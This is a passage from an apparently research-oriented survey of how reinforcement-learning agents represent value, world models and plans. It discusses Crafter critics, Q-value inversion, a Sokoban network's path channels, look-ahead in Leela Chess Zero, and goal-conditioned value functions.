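The trend is clear, but the measurements are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on from how smooth the value curve was, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers described the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

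Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis directly in other games since. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. Filan trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward from about a million steps of play in 9,925 episodes. Even with that many episodes, Filan could not find a clear representation of whether the agent had reached the coin, which counts somewhat against the "if" half of the hypothesis. But the networks were not critics and had a different design, and Filan relied partly on images optimised to produce a high output, a method that had also failed on the 2020 agent.

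### Altering states in Crafter

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) argued in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* that a critic trained only to predict reward forms a model of its environment. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Each episode has a new map and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, many of which require earlier ones. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement in an episode, 0.1 for each unit of health it regains, and −0.1 for each unit it loses. Health falls when the agent runs out of food, water or energy, and the episode ends when health reaches zero.

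The PPO agent had no memory, and it received a list of the objects in view and the contents of its inventory instead of pixels. Naderi and colleagues trained it for 100 billion steps but tested the network saved at 10 billion, when further training had begun to bring smaller gains. They recorded 10,000 episodes with this frozen network, about 9.4 million steps, and the agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of them.

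They then altered recorded states. To test the rule that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, they took the state just before the agent's first diamond in each successful episode and made four versions, one for each combination of having or lacking the diamond and the pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest value. They left out 21 states in which the agent had enough materials to make a new pickaxe. The table lists all their main tests and how often the critic's values were in the expected order.

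| Test | Expected order | States | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Highest value with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron | Highest value with both iron and a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Plant | Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water | Visible water adds most when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Food | A visible cow adds most when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.2% |
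| Inventory | A late-game inventory lowers the value, both early and late in the episode | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% |

If the critic ordered the four diamond versions at random, the right one would come first 25% of the time.

The water and food tests compare differences. For water, Naderi and colleagues set health to 2 or 9 and the agent's internal water level to 0 or 9, and calculated how much visible water added to the value in each case:

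$$\Delta_W(h,w) = V(h,w,\text{water visible}) - V(h,w,\text{no water visible})$$

The test requires $\Delta_W(2,0)$ to be positive and larger than the other three differences. At low health (2), visible water added more value when the agent's water level was 0 than when it was 9 in 98.5% of states. The figure for food was 99.8%. Most failures came from comparing low health with full health (9). With the water level at 0, visible water added more value at low health than at full health in only 85.6% of states. This may not be an error, because an agent at full health has more reward to lose from dehydration.

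Naderi and colleagues also ran the diamond, iron and plant tests on networks saved earlier in training. The results were noisy at first and improved for each item once the agent began to collect it. This pattern fits almost any account of what the critic learned, since the critic can't attach value to diamonds before they have brought reward.

### The inventory as a measure of progress

In a typical episode, the critic's value started high, fell quickly and stayed near zero for most of the remaining steps. In one example, the agent had nearly every achievement except the diamond by step 300, and the value rose again briefly when a diamond came into view around step 610. The true value follows roughly the same pattern, because each achievement gives a reward only once. But the agent has no memory, so the critic has to estimate from the current observation how many achievements remain.

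The value function does this largely from the inventory. When Naderi and colleagues took a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn, the value generally fell. In a larger test, they swapped the inventories of observations taken 20% and 80% of the way through each episode. Both observations had a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one in 89.1% of episodes, or 90.0% after excluding the 100 episodes with identical inventories.

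The inventory is a useful but imperfect clue, because gaining an item does not necessarily mean that no reward is left to earn. The shortcut can even make a useful tool lower the critic's value estimate. Collecting stone requires a wood pickaxe, yet the critic typically gave a lower value to a state with stone and the pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory shortcut and to how common stone is. They warn that a critic in a more consequential system could misjudge situations similarly.

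The critic's ranking may be partly right, however. An agent without a wood pickaxe is usually near the start of an episode and can still earn the rewards for both the pickaxe and the stone. In a swapped state, the agent's record of achievements hasn't changed, but the critic has no access to that record.

### Why episodes ended in lava

The agent walked into lava at the end of 69.0% of the recorded episodes. The share was 78.0% in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% in the others.

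The reward explains most of this. Lava ends the episode at no cost, whereas death from hunger or thirst comes after a series of health losses at 0.1 each. Regaining health doesn't fully make up for losing it, because the gain comes later. If the agent loses a unit at step $D$ and regains it at step $U$, the discounted total is

$$-0.1\,\gamma^{D-1} + 0.1\,\gamma^{U-1} < 0$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a unit lost on the next step and regained 50 steps later contributes −0.04 to the discounted return. Once the agent has little chance of another achievement, the expected return from continuing can fall below zero, while the return from entering lava is zero.

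PPO makes an agent more likely to step into lava when the value of its current state is negative. The advantage of the step is $0 - V(s)$, so in a state with a value of −0.3 it is +0.3. An agent that hasn't found a diamond can still gain reward, but a reward 300 steps away is worth only 0.05 after discounting, which is less than the penalty for losing one unit of health soon.

The recordings fit this explanation. In 99.2% of cases, the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below just before it entered lava, so health losses were likely to follow. The critic's value was negative in 71.8% of cases. In the rest, the critic predicted zero or positive return, and some of these may have been accidents or poor choices by the policy.

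When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of −2 for any death, including death in lava, it stopped ending episodes this way. It also collected diamonds and ate ripe plants, the two hardest achievements, significantly more often. The penalty makes staying alive worthwhile because discounting shrinks distant penalties, so a death 500 steps away lowers the current value by only 0.013. The original agent had therefore learned a fairly good solution to a flawed reward.

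### What the orderings establish

Because Naderi and colleagues changed part of the state and kept the rest fixed, their results show that the diamond, the pickaxe and the water level themselves affect the critic's output. Correlations in recorded play could not show this, because an agent near a diamond is usually also in a cave with a full inventory.

The 95.6% score on the diamond test is weaker evidence for a rule than it appears. A critic that simply adds 0.3 for a diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe would always rank the version with both above the version with neither, even though it has not learned that one is useless without the other. The inventory shortcut makes such a critic less likely here, because extra items usually lower the value. A direct test would check whether the diamond adds more value with the pickaxe than without it. The water and food tests make this kind of comparison,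 so they are better evidence that the critic combines facts about the state, despite their lower scores.

A network can combine facts without predicting what happens next. In training, facing a diamond led to a reward only when the agent had an iron pickaxe. A network can learn this combination from returns alone, without representing that the diamond will disappear from the map and enter the inventory. Naderi and colleagues define a world model as something that allows an agent to predict the future from past inputs, but they don't test whether the critic can predict a future state.

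All the tests used one network from one training seed, so the 10,000 episodes measure that network precisely but give little evidence about how another would turn out. The diamond, iron and plant states came from the step just before the agent earned the reward, so they don't show whether the critic's values reflect that a distant diamond is reachable. Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the agent can also mine, and water with grass, so each change removed one thing and added another. This probably matters little for diamonds, because stone is common and the agent has usually collected it already.

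They also chose the expected orderings themselves, based on the rules of the game. In the stone example, the expected ordering conflicts with the critic's values, and it isn't clear which is wrong. Playing on from the altered states many times and comparing the average returns would show which ordering is correct.

### When values determine the environment

Agents that learn Q-values for several goals provide better evidence for a model of the environment. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) asked when an environment's transition rule can be worked out from an agent's Q-values and policy, together with the reward.

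In the wall maze with a single goal, the Q-values show where a move leads. The Q-value of moving up from the start is 0.478, which is the discount factor, 0.9, times 0.531. Only one cell has a value of 0.531, so the move must lead there. The Q-value of moving right is 0.430, or 0.9 × 0.478. Since 0.478 is the value of the start itself, moving right must leave the agent where it is, which implies a wall on that side. But if the maze had a second corridor of the same length, two cells would have a value of 0.531, and the Q-values would not show which of them the upward move leads to.

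Chance makes the problem harder. An action that leads to a cell worth 0.4 or a cell worth 0.8 with equal probability has the same Q-value as one that always leads to a cell worth 0.6. Extra goals help because the same cells have different values for each goal, and a candidate transition rule $P$ has to satisfy the Bellman equation for every goal $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[\,r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\,\big] = Q_g(s,a)$$

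Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite deterministic environment, exact Q-values for one goal are enough to recover the environment's dynamics for almost every possible reward function. In a stochastic environment, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. Adding Q-values for more policies or discount factors under the same reward is generally not enough.

P-learning starts with a candidate model of the environment and adjusts it until the equation holds as nearly as possible for the agent's fixed Q-values. They tested it on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using an agent trained to bring the arm's fingertip to four positions. The agent's Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. A policy trained entirely inside that model was close to optimal on new goals, including reaching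 a given joint velocity, although the original agent's rewards had depended only on position.

Some of this accuracy may come from the extraction method. In MountainCar, where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues extracted one model from an agent trained on positions and another from an agent trained on velocities. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with different goals learn similar models, but a bias in the method could also give both models the same errors. The agent clearly contributes to the accuracy too. Across Reacher networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

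Even a perfect extraction would show that the Q-values contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. It would not show that the network computes future states when it produces a value. A plain table of exact Q-values for the wall maze contains the same information and predicts nothing. The results also don't extend to the Crafter critic, which outputs V instead of Q and receives only part of the state. (Evidence of planning inside policy networks is a separate matter.)

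### Signs that a critic's model is partial

Garcin and colleagues found that a separate PPO critic gained information about which states follow one another but lost information about the action taken in between. This makes sense because V averages over the policy's own actions. Such a critic may represent what usually happens next under the current policy, but a model for choosing between actions also has to represent what each action would do.

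Garcin and colleagues proved that a representation preserves the Markov property if it keeps all the available information of both kinds. Its current state and the action are then enough to predict its next state. Separating the networks moved the actor and the critic in opposite directions on the two measures, so neither came closer on both. The sum of the two measures did not correlate significantly with performance. An agent can evidently perform well without a representation that could serve as a complete simulator.

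Filan's reward networks show that a network can predict rewards accurately and still miss a lot about its environment. Their task was easier than a critic's because they only had to predict the reward for a single step, given the images before and after it. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. On held-out steps, the two main networks had squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average.

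Filan then edited the images from 16 steps in which the agent reached the coin. On the original images, both networks predicted an average reward of 9.7. When Filan moved the coin above the agent, so that the agent jumped up into it, the predictions fell to 0.15 and 0.3, although the correct prediction was still 10. On images of random noise, the average predictions were between 7 and 71. Linear probes recovered the distance between the agent and the coin only imprecisely, even when the coin was visible.

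These networks had learned something that goes along with reaching the coin in ordinary play, but not contact with the coin in general. A critic could have the same weakness. Tests like those in Crafter probably wouldn't reveal it, because the diamond, iron and plant states all came from the agent's own successful play.

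## What happens inside a policy network before it acts?

Most of the methods described so far only show what a policy network's action probabilities depend on. In three networks, researchers have also traced part of the computation that produces them. A maze agent tracks where its goal is, an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban assembles a route before following it, and a chess network represents moves it could make later in the game. Researchers disagree about whether the last two are planning, partly because they define planning differently.

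### A maze network that tracks the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a convolutional network with 15 layers and 3.5 million weights in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It had trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 Procgen mazes, earning a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, a habit from training. In a few mazes it reached neither.

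To find out what decides whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, researchers collected 5,239 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the two places part, and fitted a simple statistical model to the outcomes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of the mazes. A model with three distances was right in 82.4%. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the walking distance. Walls make it a poor guide to the length of the trip, so the agent seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

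About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid whose activations correspond to locations in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven with high activations where the cheese was. They replaced the activations of these eleven channels with ones recorded in a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the action mainly through the location of the cheese, though they carry a little other information.

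The researchers could also redirect the agent by hand. They set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer alone. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the $n$ moves that lead straight to the chosen square and calculated their geometric mean:

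$$\bar{p} = (p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this path probability averaged 0.647 over all reachable squares with one channel edited, and 0.695 with all eleven edited. Because the probabilities multiply at each step, at these rates the difference roughly doubles the chance of walking a ten-step path without a detour, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. The network must therefore also register the cheese outside the eleven channels. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

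Mini and colleagues tried a second kind of edit, using a "cheese vector" computed as the difference between the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese in 100 test mazes, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did nothing. These one-sided effects are a reason to doubt that the vectors simply control how strongly the agent pursues each goal.

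These experiments show where the network represents a goal, but they don't explain how the network uses the cheese's location to choose the right first step.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

Researchers know much more about networks that play Sokoban, a game in which the player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The playable area is only 8 × 8 squares, but solving Sokoban on grids of any size is PSPACE-complete, which theorists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems.

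The agents in these studies use a design called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers with memory, each with 32 channels laid out like the board. For every move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each run is called a tick, and the last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick. The memory also carries over from one move to the next. Training is model-free, meaning the agent has no simulator to consult and no built-in search procedure. It learns from rewards with an actor-critic method.

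A Sokoban-playing agent performs better when it gets extra computation before it acts. Researchers can feed it the same observation several times and ignore the actions it chooses, so that its internal state changes while the board doesn't. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six of these thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on levels with long solutions. On levels the agent solved only with thinking steps, without them it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early. The extra computation seems to help by preventing early pushes that make the level unsolvable.

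The agent also gives itself extra time to compute. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five moves. Giving the agent six thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles, as expected if it uses them to compute. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these agents stood still, while the total time they spent on cycles and waiting stayed about the same.

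### Three tests for planning

An agent that plans should benefit from more time, but other mechanisms could produce the same benefit. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a DRC agent. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To test for this, they used linear probes to look for plans in the activations, watched how the plans formed and changed, and edited them to see whether the agent's behavior changed accordingly.

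The researchers used probes to look for two concepts for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Both depend on the rest of the episode, so the researchers could label a square only after the agent had finished playing.

The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe received only the 32 activations at a single square of one layer. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, they scored the probes with macro F1, which measures success on each of the five answers and averages the results. If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be 90% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.19. The probes did far better than baseline probes given the raw board. Adding the activations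 of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

Taufeeque and colleagues, who studied their own DRC agent at the same time, got similar results on hard levels. Their probe for box pushes had an F1 of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 moves in advance.

When the probes' outputs are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from one tick to the next. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the arrows first marked an obvious route that was blocked by a wall, then switched to a longer one. In others, two boxes swapped targets. When the researchers gave the agent five thinking steps (15 extra ticks) in 1,000 episodes, the probes' score rose over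 those ticks, so the arrows matched the agent's later actions more closely.

This is the weakest of the three tests, because a route that changes after running into a wall could be either a plan that the agent evaluated and rejected or a rough first guess that later ticks refine. Bush and colleagues present this evidence as qualitative and rely more on the interventions.

For those, they designed levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally took the short one. A probe recognises an answer $k$ by comparing the activations with a vector $w_k$. Adding that vector to the activations $g_{x,y}$ at a square should therefore write the answer into the plan:

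$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

In one set of 200 levels, the agent had two routes to walk, and in another set, a box had two routes to its target. The researchers wrote "never" on squares of the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control edits used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

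| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Control | Box takes long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates of the control edits varied widely between random vectors, so the margins are less precise than they appear in the table. But the edits did more than block a route. The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest.

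The levels were simple, and the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every move. On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues needed a more precise edit to get any effect. Their edit changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted any that worked, a measure that allows for pushes that would obviously lock the level. When they stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan. Edits to the agent's own path mostly failed, succeeding in 7.1% and 20.7% of cases on the same two measures.

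Bush and colleagues also tracked the agent over its first 50 million training steps. Thinking steps began to help reliably only once the probes could decode the plans well. This is only a correlation, since both improve with training, but it is what we would expect if the plans caused the benefit.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of language-model agents the trained Sokoban agent and the research question but withheld the original paper and web access. The team partly replicated the original work, and its reports contained 75.8% of the paper's main findings on average. It did best at finding plans with probes, had more trouble with interventions, and did not discover that plans grow from both ends. The replication isn't fully independent, because Chung also worked on the original paper and the paper may have been in the language models'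 training data.

### How the network assembles a route

The probes show what the plan contains at each tick. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network computes it, mainly by reading the weights. They found that the plan can be seen without probes, because 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of it directly. They call these path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there.

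The computation starts when one set of kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input, responds to the boxes, targets and agent on the board. These kernels activate a few squares next to those objects in the path channels, and the activated squares become the ends of possible routes.

Other kernels then extend these ends. In a "box right" channel, one kernel copies activation from each square to the next square on the right, and another copies it to the left, back from the target. Suppose a box has to travel six squares along a corridor, so the plan needs six arrows, the first on the box's square and the last next to the target. If each pass adds one arrow at each end, the route is complete after two passes. Extending it from the box alone would take five. The real network has several channels for each direction in different layers, so its plans can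 spread more than one square per move.

A third kind of kernel makes turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Its weights are smaller than those for straight lines, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

Walls and targets stop a route by adding negative activation to the path channels. The kernels that extend a route by spreading positive activation also spread negative activation, so when a route runs into a dead end, the negative values travel back along it and erase the last stretch. An alternative that branched off earlier can then grow. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing back from the target went up, turned, and hit a wall. The negative activation spread back and erased the turn, and a different branch connected with the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the plan went through the wall.

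In 512 levels, they repeated this intervention wherever a planned square had faded next to a square with negative activation. The intervention kept the planned square active in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for near ones. The second figure is probably lower because negative activation also has other functions in those channels.

One of those jobs is choosing between routes. If a box could go either down or right from its square, the "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other at that square, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a few ticks. Without the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Channels for distant moves don't inhibit each other this way, so the network can store a later push through a square that another box has to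 cross first.

Finally, the network converts the box's route into moves for the agent, which has to stand behind the box to push it. Four channels pick out the agent's next move, four more spread it over the whole board, and the output layers read the action from this second set.

To check this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Direct edits to the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes. For the agent channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probes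 also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Four other networks the researchers trained from different random starting points had the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels, and a similar competition between directions. The account leaves 21 channels unlabeled and doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and continue with another. A small, apparently irrelevant change, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes makes the agent switch to a worse plan.

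### Larger levels than in training

The network trained only on 10 × 10 levels (including the outer walls), and its output layers accept no other size, but the convolutional layers before them can process a board of any size. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layers, which had about 800,000 weights, with a simple 135-parameter probe. The probe reads the next action at every square and combines the results for the whole board. On medium-difficulty levels, it chose the same action as the original output layers 77.9% of the time.

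This let the agent solve some levels that were too large for the original network to take as input. In a collection of levels made by people, it solved 64 of 484 that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions and 38 of 203 that were larger in only one, compared with 221 of 486 that fit within the training size. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels and roughly three to four times as many boxes.

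The method failed on some easy levels, however. The only difficulty in a zig-zag corridor is its length, and the agent solved every version up to 15 × 15 but none that were larger, however long it had to compute. It failed because activation weakens as a route gets longer, and in a large level the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2. The agent then solved zig-zags up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end. A larger factor could trap the plan in a loop. The researchers predicted this repair from the weights and made it without retraining, which is good evidence that they understand at least this part of the network.

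### Look-ahead in a chess network

A DRC network's layout matches the Sokoban board, and its repeated ticks suit step-by-step computation, so plans may be unusually easy to find in it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built to win games. The engine combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, but the researchers switched off the search and studied the policy network alone. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares and outputs a probability for every legal move in one pass. It learned these probabilities by imitating the results of searches.

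Many chess moves need no look-ahead, so the researchers selected positions that probably require it. They started with 900,000 puzzles in which only one move wins. They discarded puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve or that Leela itself got wrong, which left 22,500. Below, the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move.

In their first experiment, they changed a detail of the position, such as one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then copied the activations of a single square from the changed position into the original one. If a square's activations matter for the choice, the correct move should become less likely. They measured the drop in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the tenth layer, copying the activations of the square where the *third* move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough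 to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential square in each puzzle among those with no obvious role, the average drop was only 0.55.

The second experiment concerned attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Deleting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the right first move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads link squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. In puzzles where the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information about where the rook would land, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

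A simple probe could predict the landing square of the third move from the trained network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, along a single line of play. They did not test whether it compares several lines. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

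A later study of the same network, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found signs of Leela's following moves too, the fifth and, weakly, the seventh. Cruz also examined 609 positions in which the network split its preference between two good moves. Disturbing the square of the later move in one line often made the network favor the other line, which is some evidence that it weighs alternatives. But the results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the same square and when checkmate was near, and in some types of puzzle no single head mattered much.

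Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the end. They repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as usual, with somewhat smaller effects. In 68.3% of them, the network finally chose a quiet move, and the solution usually involved a sacrifice.

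Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favor safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after its chosen move. They have not worked out how the network implements its preference for safety.

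### Planning or pattern completion?

A skeptic could accept nearly all of these findings and still deny that the networks plan. On this view, the networks learned many patterns in training, and they appear to plan when they complete a familiar one. Cruz says the chess experiments can't settle whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. How much of this disagreement is factual depends on the definition of planning.

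| Definition | What it requires | Does the Sokoban agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional definition in reinforcement learning | Using an explicit model of the environment to choose actions by their predicted long-term consequences | No, its design has no explicit model |
| Bush and colleagues | Forming plans, evaluating them by predicted consequences and being influenced by them | Largely, though evaluation is the weakest part |
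| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), "plan" | A sequence of future actions that a simple probe can read and an edit can change | Yes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), "search" | Generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best | Partly |

The conventional definition of planning excludes every model-free agent, so it can't be used to test whether such an agent has learned to plan. Bush and colleagues therefore relaxed it to require that the agent predict the consequences of its actions, without specifying how it does so.

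In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan inside the network but no search, though they had low confidence in the second finding. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations, and the thinking time a level needed did not match the amount of work a standard search program had to do. Their 2025 account describes something closer to search. The extension kernels represent where a push moves a box, which is part of a model of the environment, and the network holds competing routes at the same time and selects one.

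The network does not properly compare outcomes. The researchers set up a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares and started the network with both routes two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one, even though every move carries a penalty. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally takes short routes because they connect first, so it gets the benefit of comparing lengths without representing them. Taufeeque and colleagues nonetheless regard the strength of a route as a kind of learned value and conclude that the agent optimizes internally. That seems a fair description of how routes compete, but the choice of the 13-square route shows that this "value" is not an estimate of return.

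The result is a search, even though each kernel completes a pattern by extending a line of arrows by one more arrow. A standard way for a computer to find a path through a maze also applies one local rule repeatedly, marking the squares next to the start, then the squares next to those, and so on. Stronger evidence of search is that the Sokoban agent produces routes it has not stored and withdraws them when they fail, including on boards larger than any it trained on.

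The chess evidence is less conclusive. Information about a later move is present in the network and affects its first move, but nobody has traced how the network arrives at that later move. A network trained on many sacrifices followed by a capture and checkmate could recognise the whole sequence at once, and its activations would then contain the later moves even though it had not derived them step by step. The strong dependence on puzzle type fits this explanation, but the heads that follow the movement of particular pieces fit it less well, because they appear to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

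The question is still open for the maze network under all of these definitions. Mini and colleagues found where the network represents the cheese, but they did not look for a representation of a route.

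## Can one value function serve many goals and rewards?

An ordinary value function is valid for only one reward. If the goal in the wall maze moved into the dead end below the start, every value on the map would be wrong, even though the walls had not changed. To avoid retraining the network for each new goal, researchers either give it the goal as an extra input, or train it to predict what the agent will encounter and then combine those predictions with the rewards to calculate values.

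Both approaches have limits. Shallow networks often estimate the distance to a goal as a straight line, ignoring walls. Predictions of what the agent will encounter carry over to new rewards more easily than to new environments, and no representation of limited size is exact for every reward.

### Value as a distance to the goal

A goal-conditioned value function $V(s,g)$ gives the expected return from state $s$ when the agent is trying to reach goal $g$. When nothing is random and only entering the goal pays, as in the wall maze, the optimal value $V^*(s,g)$ is $\gamma^{d-1}$ for a goal $d$ steps away. The number of steps therefore follows from the value:

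$$d = 1 + \frac{\ln V^*(s,g)}{\ln \gamma}$$

The start's value of 0.478 converts to a shortest path of eight steps. Park, Mann and Levine (2025) point out in *Dual Goal Representations* that the value is a transformation of the shortest path's length.

Converting a value into a number of steps is less exact when outcomes are random. If an action reaches the goal in either 1 step or 21, with equal probability, its value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.56. A path that always takes about 6.5 steps has the same value, but the action takes 11 steps on average.

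Shortest-path lengths obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C never takes longer than going from A to B and then to C. They can also differ by direction, since an agent may be able to jump off a ledge that it can't climb. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes a method, QRL, that builds these properties into the network.

The choice of goal doesn't change how the environment responds to an action, so one recorded episode can train the network for many goals. For example, a walk through the wall maze that misses its goal but ends in the top right corner can still be used to train the network to reach that corner.

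Park and colleagues also use distances to describe goals. In the wall maze, they would replace the picture of the goal with a list of the number of steps to it from every cell, such as eight from the start and seven from the cell above it. They proved that such a list contains enough information for an optimal policy. Two pictures of the same place get the same list even if their background noise differs.

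One method trains a value function that multiplies a state vector by a goal vector, then gives the goal vector to a separate policy. It raised one learning algorithm's average success rate from 34% to 41% on 13 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn from recorded data to control simulated robots and solve puzzles. It failed completely on two of the benchmark's puzzles with image input, where policies given the original goal image succeeded 22% and 65% of the time. This was probably because the network processed the current image and the goal image separately, since those policies also dropped to 0% when they did the same.

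### Missing the walls

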